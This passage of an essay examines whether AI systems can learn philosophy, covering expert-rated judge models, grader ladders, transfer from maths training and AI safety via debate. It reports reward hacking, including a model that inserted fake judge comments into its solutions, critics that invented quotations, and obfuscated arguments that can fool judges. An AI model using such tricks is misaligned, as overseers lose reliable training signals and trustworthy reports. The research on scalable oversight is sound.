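A model trained on LMCA learns mainly to predict the ratings of one person, Cooper. It can average out her random slips, much as Goldberg's formulas did for his clinicians, but it would keep any mistake she makes consistently. Her colleagues' ratings are some evidence that she has few eccentricities, but these colleagues worked on the same project and had discussed the scoring together. Philosophers at Oxford and Harvard absorbed opposite views of the analytic–synthetic distinction, and the raters may likewise agree partly because they learned philosophy from similar people. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

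Raters can agree fully even when a question is still open. All three raters gave the better critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument the highest possible score for strength. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 is only a claim about one woman's accuracy, like the claim that everything in a certain encyclopedia is true, and that it has moral consequences only in combination with premise 1. This reply may well fail, but philosophers could reasonably disagree about it, and a model trained on the ratings would learn to treat the question as settled.

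Raters can't always score an argument without taking sides on its conclusion. One position in LMCA is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The selected child would not otherwise have existed, so selection harms nobody in that sense. Many people find this view intuitive, and a rater who relies only on that intuition will give the critique a fairly high score, while one who also considers the well-known objections to the view will give it a lower one. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance but did not always agree on where it should be.

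Good ratings of individual arguments also don't determine what to conclude from the arguments together. Suppose that two critiques of utilitarianism should each reduce a believer's confidence by 30%. If they are independent, 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original confidence remains. If they are two versions of the same intuition about trolleys, about 70% remains. Someone has to judge how much the critiques overlap, and none of the seven ratings measures that.

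Researchers could test fairly cheaply how much the raters' shared background matters. They could have philosophers from rival schools, such as Kantians and utilitarians, or theists and atheists, rate the same 52 critiques without conferring. If they agreed about as closely as Cooper's colleagues did before their meetings, the ratings would be much more credible as a measure of quality.

### Training against the judge

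A developer would want to use the judge as a reward model to train a second model to write critiques that the judge scores highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes this as the next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major problem, but the experimenters had not yet tried this training.

For this use, the judge must very rarely give weak critiques high scores. Suppose a model writes 1,000 critiques, of which 10 are excellent and 990 are weak, and the judge gives all the excellent ones at least 0.9. If it also gives that score to 29% of the weak ones, as the untrained Qwen model did with model-written critiques, about 287 weak critiques will score at least 0.9, along with the 10 excellent ones. The trained judge gave none of the 58 weak critiques in the test set a score that high. But if its true error rate were 5%, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance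 of making no errors on 58 critiques. With a 5% error rate, about 50 of the 990 weak critiques would score at least 0.9, five for every excellent one.

Training would then make matters worse by teaching the model to write more of whatever had fooled the judge. The weak critiques in LMCA are only limited preparation for this. The researchers deliberately included some that earlier AI judges had disagreed about or overrated, but no model had been trained against this particular judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

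Developers could respond by having experts rate the critiques that exploit the judge, then retraining the judge on those ratings. An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so rating a thousand would take around four working weeks, while a model could write another thousand almost immediately. This might be practical for a few rounds, but it would work only for tricks that the experts can recognize. If a model found a wrong argument that persuaded Cooper and her colleagues, they would rate it highly and the judge would learn to do the same.

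### AI systems that grade their successors

If human raters are too slow, or eventually not good enough, AI systems might replace them. Bentham's Bulldog calls his version of this the escalating ladder plan. In it, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce systems somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, although they would treat a conclusion as wild as a flat Earth as a sign of bad reasoning.

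A small part of this already works. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position, then have a second model rate it using the scoring guide and three existing critiques with their human ratings. They report that the second model's rating is fairly accurate. But this method relies on human ratings, and graders further up the ladder would be judging philosophy that no human could rate reliably.

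The plan depends on graders being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, does very good work than to match it, though people know he is excellent partly because other philosophers have told them so. It is plausible that recognizing good work is easier than producing it for many philosophical tasks. Thinking of a counterexample like Gettier's is hard, for example, but a student can follow it in minutes. The claim is much less plausible for verdicts on cases. Someone who cannot decide whether the driver among fake barns knows that he sees a barn will not recognize the right answer when a better philosopher gives it.

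Untrained models have not been very good at recognizing quality either. The Qwen model gave an average of 0.72 to model-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, and it improved because people corrected it. People could not correct the models above the first few rungs of the ladder. Random mistakes by successive graders might cancel out, but a shared preference would build up. If each generation overrated elegant arguments by 0.03 more than its grader did, the tenth would overrate them by 0.3, nearly a third of the scale.

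Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the plan could fail. The ideal Kantian might be as skilled as the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would never settle which of them is right. Or, beyond some level of skill, recognizing good philosophy might no longer be easier than doing it. He would find that surprising, since recognizing good work seems to be easier than producing it in other subjects. But in most of those subjects, graders sometimes learn they were wrong.

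He suggests running several ladders and trusting the answers they agree on. Language models learn from much the same text, so they could all make the same mistake. It would help to have philosophers with opposing views start the ladders. If a ladder started by Kantians and one started by utilitarians both ended at the same moral theory, the original graders' opinions could not easily explain the agreement. If each ladder ended close to its founders' views, the later generations would probably have inherited their graders' opinions along with their skills.

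## Whether reasoning trained on checkable problems carries over to philosophy

Developers might avoid relying on graders of philosophy by training a model on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers without an expert. If the model learns to reason well on those problems, it might reason the same way about free will or abortion and reach better answers there too, even though nobody rewarded it for them.

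Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever the model did on the way to a correct answer. That may include methods philosophers also use, such as testing a general claim on a simple case, going back to question an assumption, or giving up an approach that wasn't working, so the training could carry over to philosophy. But it also reinforces habits that suit mathematics in particular, such as searching for a known formula or assuming that the problem has a single answer.

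A mathematics problem also usually comes with its premises, whereas philosophers mostly have to decide which premises to accept. A model could therefore earn many rewards for correct proofs without having to make that decision.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, has proposed using checkable questions to choose between ways of forming beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or policy for deciding what to believe. The systems might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they favor verdicts on particular cases over general principles, and how they trade off a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. The developers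 would test all the systems on subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about ethics.

Bach and Brenner similarly assume that people can apply standards from everyday life and science to philosophy. Shulman's version has a clear advantage because developers could probably create a set of AI systems that differ almost only in how much they trust simplicity, which nobody can do with human philosophers.

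The test can only select for differences that affect the checkable answers. Suppose twenty systems differ only in how they treat moral intuitions, and this doesn't affect the accuracy of their forecasts. Each has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, and they make their mistakes independently. By luck alone, the best of the twenty will typically get about 82% right. The developers would then adopt that system's approach to moral intuitions, although the test gave them no information about it. A longer test would shrink the winner's lead, but the choice would be just as arbitrary.

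A policy that helped with checkable questions but did harm elsewhere would be worse. People's intuitions about physics are often wrong, such as the intuition that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. A system that ignored such intuitions would probably do well in physics. But if intuitions are the main evidence about whether a bystander may push a man off a footbridge, the same policy would leave the system with very little evidence on that question.

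Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail in this way. Reasoning about checkable subjects might mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics, a system that started with the wrong intuitions might not be helped by any amount of reasoning. He replies that if this method doesn't work, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured that an AI system had the right answers. A reader on Forethought's site questioned this reply but agreed that nobody would be assured. If the reply is correct, it is a reason to doubt every plan of this kind, including Shulman's. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several of the most accurate systems. That would average out their individual quirks, but not a fault that the test had selected for in all of them.

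Researchers could test part of the assumption by ranking the systems on mathematics and physics, then seeing whether the ranking holds for medical diagnosis or economic forecasting, where answers can also be checked. If the same systems did best in subjects with little in common, it would be more plausible that they would do well in philosophy. But each subject might have a different winner, which would not be surprising because human expertise is often limited to particular tasks. The developers would then not know which system to consult about ethics.

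### Does thinking for longer help?

Existing models provide some indirect evidence about transfer. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models learn to do this largely on mathematics and code. If the skill is general, it should also help them judge philosophical arguments.

Cooper and colleagues tested this in 2025 on LMCA, their set of expert-rated critiques. They measured each model's error in ranking critiques of the same position. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. The table shows four of their ten comparisons.

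| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Small and its reasoning counterpart, Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended reasoning reduced the error in six of the ten comparisons, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, and each score had an uncertainty of about ±0.02. Cooper and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve a model's ratings. Their best guess was that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that this training does not generalize to conceptual questions.

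That guess may be right, but the test is weak evidence for it. Even without extended reasoning, a model could write out an analysis before giving its ratings, as Claude Opus 4 did when it overrated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. So the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. In six of the ten pairs, it also compared a single model with extended reasoning switched on and off. The model had the same mathematical training in both cases, so the comparison could not detect what it had learned from that training.

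The other four pairs are closer to a test of transfer, because they compare separately trained versions of a model. The reasoning version did better in three of them, although by 0.004 or less in two of those.

Models may also fail to use the time they have. Cooper and colleagues call the Aunt Dahlia mistake fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models a few examples first could make them reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

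In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared ratings that models gave immediately with ratings they gave after reasoning. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by nearly a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. It reduced the error of the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B by only about 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100. The Opus results averaged eight immediate ratings but only three reasoned ones, which if anything favoured the immediate ratings. The test was small, however, and two models are too few to show that more capable models gain more from reasoning.

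Both results could be true of the same model, if some reasoning helps a lot and further reasoning adds little. So they don't show that reasoning failed to transfer in 2025 and had begun to transfer by 2026.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine three tests into a single score, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Judging the critiques in LMCA counts for 60%, consistency on ACCoRD for 20%, and the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) for 20%. DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions about how to choose when other people or machines can predict the choice, or when copies of the chooser face the same decision. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the LMCA raters, wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked all of them independently.

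Questions like these can have correct answers even though philosophers disagree about what to do. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever choice would be better news. People who take only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while people who take both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends whichever choice would bring about the better result. Nothing can now change what is in the closed box, so it recommends taking both, which always brings $1,000 more.

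Anyone can calculate that evidential decision theory would switch to recommending both boxes if the predictor were right less than 50.05% of the time, but calculation can't show whether the theory is right.

According to Epoch AI, DTBench scores models only on its 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and not on another 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. This is good evidence that models can work out what a precise philosophical theory implies, which is the philosophical task most like mathematics, but it is no evidence that they can tell which decision theory is correct.

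The highest realistic score on the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100), because even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Since DTBench has little room left for improvement, further progress will have to come mainly from judging arguments and being consistent.

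Earlier that month OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the solutions extraordinarily impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR assessed AI agents as having significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, but reported signs that they were exceptionally strong where they could try many approaches with few resources and easily verify progress.

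The index is consistent with such a gap but cannot measure it, because a score of 73.6 on the index and 98% on a mathematics test are not on a common scale. AI systems can show that they have surpassed mathematicians by proving what no mathematician could prove, but a model that judged arguments better than the LMCA raters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Some of the apparent gap could therefore come from how researchers have to measure philosophical ability.

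### Why rising scores do not isolate transfer

Newer models judge arguments better, but the index does not show why. Between generations, developers may make models larger, improve the pretraining text, train for longer on mathematics and code, and collect more work by experts, and any of these alone could raise the LMCA score. In the Qwen experiment, a few hundred expert ratings improved the model's judgment without further training in mathematics. As Epoch AI notes, LMCA is not public, which makes it less likely that developers have trained on its ratings. But they could have used similar ratings by other experts.

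Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index began rising steadily at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, which fits transfer. However, Epoch AI's index of general capability has also risen in a straight line since then. Its highest scores have gone up by 14 points a year overall, and by 6 among models without extended reasoning. The Conceptual Reasoning Index could be divided in the same way. If models without extended reasoning had improved on it as fast as the others, training in reasoning would be unlikely to explain the rise.

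In the 2025 LMCA results, models that were better in general were usually better at judging critiques too. GPT-5's error was 0.080, about half that of a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, since training a model to please its users could have made its judgment worse. The results make it hard to fully accept the claim in williawa's *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (2026) that current models' relative weakness at conceptual reasoning is almost independent of their overall capability.

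In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many tests, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. General ability seems to explain much, but not all, of how well models judge arguments. That ability may also have come from many sources besides checkable problems.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would make two copies of one pretrained model, train the first with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, and give the second the same amount of further training on ordinary text. Neither copy would receive expert ratings of arguments. If the first copy then judged critiques clearly better than the second, and repeating the experiment gave the same result, the extra skill would have come from training on the checkable problems.

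The researchers could also check which critiques the model had become better at judging. If it improved only on critiques that misread the position or draw an invalid conclusion, that would suggest it had learned to check inferences. Improvement on critiques like the one that compares being born without legs to having the government remove them would be more surprising. But the LMCA raters still disagreed about that critique after hours of discussion, so it would be hard to confirm that the model had improved.

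## Whether debate or self-play can give philosophy a way to win

Go programs became far better than any human player without anyone having to judge their moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by self-play, or playing against itself. The rules determined who won each game, and training adjusted the program to choose winning moves more often. Before long, nobody could have judged its moves reliably. The program also always had an opponent of its own strength, so the games never became too easy to learn from.

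Philosophers respond to each other's arguments much as Go players respond to each other's moves, but philosophy has no scoring rule to decide who won. If someone could supply one, a model might improve at philosophy by arguing with itself millions of times, as AlphaZero improved at Go by playing against itself.

### A judge in place of the rules

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which a human judge determines the winner, as the rules do in Go. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win. Both systems may give the same answer, so the rules do not force either to defend a falsehood.

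The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, training systems to win will also train them to be honest. But Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out.

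Debate can also reduce a huge question to a small one. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge has no time to count them, but Bob can make Alice give separate totals for the numbers below and above 500,000. If the two totals add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong, and Bob picks that one and makes her split it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations could in theory settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

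The dispute about primes ends with a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed. A debate about utilitarianism might narrow in the same way, from the whole theory to the claim that a bystander may push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but the judge could check that claim only against an intuition.

Counting points settles who won a game of Go, but the judge decides who won a debate, so a system trained to win debates will learn whatever sways the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe what they want to hear, and suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. They also accept that someone could trust debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

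### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions whose answers they know, because they could not otherwise tell whether it had led judges to the truth. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds, before judges who could not see the story. A tool marked the debaters' genuine quotations as verified. After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

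Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In debate, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate because it helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than it helped the opponent.

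That is the pattern debate needs to show, but part of the benefit came from passing hidden facts to the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better after a debate than when it answered alone. Thought experiments are more like the tasks where the judge had the same information than like the hidden stories, since everyone who reads about the stopped clock has all the facts.

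Debate also seems to help people who begin with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) questioned 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored a possible one. People who think such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the wrong answer. In the main experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the answers. Consultancy did not help. The improvement is useful, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results were mixed when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall.

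*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

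Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions make sense, and both are hard to meet in philosophy. Nobody can show that a critic is better than the judge at telling true theories of knowledge from false ones. The judge can check whether the critic has described a theory correctly, but can't test whether a disputed premise is true the way a programmer can test code by running it.

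Some research has moved closer to philosophy by using subjective questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the result its title describes, but the study's design made it impossible to measure whether the judges were right.

### Training a model to win

In most of these experiments, the models debated without learning from the result. An early attempt to train debaters, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), improved judge accuracy by about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

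Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the correct answers only to measure its accuracy. In the condition without debate, the model wrote solutions, and a smaller, much weaker model rewarded those it judged correct. The model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time.

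In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without debate. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6%, and did not collapse afterwards. Training the model directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed almost half of the gap.

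This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a training signal from reward hacking, but the game needed careful adjustment. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Even with a limit, it learned to quibble about the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it also learned to invent quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

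The researchers could see the difference between the two conditions because they had an answer key. If they had trained a model on arguments about free will, they could have seen the reward rise without knowing whether the arguments were improving or the judge was becoming less reliable. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without verifiable answers.

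### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater can sometimes win with an argument that both sides know is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fairly quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to find the factors to say reliably which one, and to keep doing so as the dishonest debater splits the claims further.

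Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. They may contain so many steps that checking a few at random would probably miss an error. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would also pass the check, and a dishonest opponent could still insist that it contains a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the example with RSA-2048 would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than finding its factors. But when they had people debate physics problems, a dishonest debater could apparently construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. They knew of no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

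Philosophers have long dealt with arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Zeno argued that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise that had a head start. People were sure he was wrong long before they could explain exactly where his argument failed, because they had seen fast runners overtake slow ones. When an argument concludes that nobody has free will, no similar observation settles whether the conclusion is true. A philosopher who insists that the argument must have a flaw may be right, or may just be unwilling to accept the conclusion.

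*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until a person can judge what remains. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that even she cannot find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice using a similar amount of computation to hers.

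But Bob can also defeat some good arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. (The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a later version fixed this.) Suppose that a conclusion requires 20 independent premises. If each is 98% likely, the chance that all are true is 67%, but if each is 95% likely, it is 36%. Few people can judge probabilities that finely. Philosophical arguments usually have fewer premises, but the premises are much less certain. With four independent premises, lowering each from 90% to 80% reduces the chance that all are true from 66% to 41%.

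The proof also uses people's judgments about the simplest claims as its standard of truth. These rules would make it harder for a debater to hide a false step among many others, but a judge who was mistaken about the footbridge case would still pick the wrong winner.

### Persuasion without accuracy

AI systems are already very good at swaying people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues from British politics where they expected to be most persuasive, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then tried to persuade members of the public in text conversations, and the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters moved these ratings by 8.3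 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit reduced the average number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

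The people being persuaded could hardly tell false claims from true ones. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. They were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a judge who provides a training signal gives a verdict immediately, before the effect can fade.

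These people heard only one side, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. An opponent could have exposed the false claims. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater needs to refute only one of the other side's arguments, so someone who made 37 claims would give the opponent 37 chances to do so. But the judge has to apply that rule, and Irving and colleagues admit that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

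Hackenburg and colleagues could count false claims because statements about British policy can be checked. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where persuasive skill did help the judge reach the truth, the judge could rely on a tool that verified quotations. A debater arguing about free will could persuade a judge with premises that no fact-checker could mark as true or false.

### The Counterexample Game

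Philosophers sometimes play a game with more definite moves than an open debate. One player defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Gettier used counterexamples of this kind to attack the definition of knowledge. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), language models played the game with 20 concepts, including friend, game, neighbour, lying and forgiving. Each game started with a simple definition by Drucker, a philosopher, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend.

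One version of the game ran for 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash picked at random to make each move. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds. Opus also assessed the counterexamples and definitions from both versions. To check its verdicts, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from its self-play games.

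Some of the models' counterexamples worked, but others did not. One model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the match. All five people agreed that poker is still a game, so the definition fails. A model also challenged a definition that required neighbours to live in close proximity, using the example of a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. All five rejected this counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

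On average, the five human raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. The reported disagreements imply that when Opus accepted a counterexample, a human rater rejected it 53% of the time. If developers had used Opus to decide who won, about half of the attacking player's rewards would have been for counterexamples that a philosopher would reject. A judge trained on expert ratings might be stricter, but it would still be learning the experts' verdicts.

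The human raters did not agree closely with each other either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. One proposed counterexample to a definition of games was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four raters said this was not a game, so the definition was right to exclude it, while the fifth thought it plausibly was one. Opus accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that psychologists classify make-believe as a kind of game.

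In the 50-round games, the definitions' accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The models tended to add exceptions for particular cases instead of finding a better idea. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, but the accuracy ratings suggest that this was not because the definitions had become nearly perfect. A model that has to revise its definition after every counterexample, even a bad one, will keep adding unnecessary conditions.

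Newer models might play better, and Drucker and Mahowald did not test how people would do over the same number of rounds. The models also were not trained on their wins and losses, so the experiment was not self-play in AlphaZero's sense. Training might have taught the attacker to find better cases, but only if it had rewarded the right moves.

### Moves that both sides must accept

As with Gettier's cases, both players can check what a precise definition implies about a case, but they can't check whether the verdict on the case is right. A player can therefore always save a definition by rejecting the verdict, for example by saying that a miserable poker professional is not playing a game.

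A computer could check whether some other moves succeed. If the players write their arguments in a formal language, one can win by describing a possible situation in which the other's premises are true and the conclusion is false, or by proving that the other's stated principles contradict each other. A player can also win by showing that a quotation is false.

Barnes and Christiano devised another promising way to deal with ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what was said afterward. A debater who uses "free" in one sense early on and in another later is likely to give inconsistent answers, and the opponent can show these to the judge. Recognizing such an inconsistency is usually much easier than deciding whether anyone is free.

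Developers could build a self-play game from these moves alone. A model that played it millions of times would probably become very good at exposing invalid arguments, ambiguous terms and hidden contradictions, and so be a valuable critic. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes that few problems come in the form of a game between two opponents. This game could also reward bad philosophy, because a player could avoid losing by accepting every unwelcome consequence. A negative utilitarian who says that nobody should stop the painless bomb is consistent, so no move in the game could defeat that position.

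A player could also avoid losing by claiming very little. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, but they recognize that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. In Go, a player who refuses to take territory loses when the points are counted. To make a philosophical sceptic lose, the game's designers would have to decide how much a reasonable person ought to believe, which is one of the questions they wanted the players to answer.
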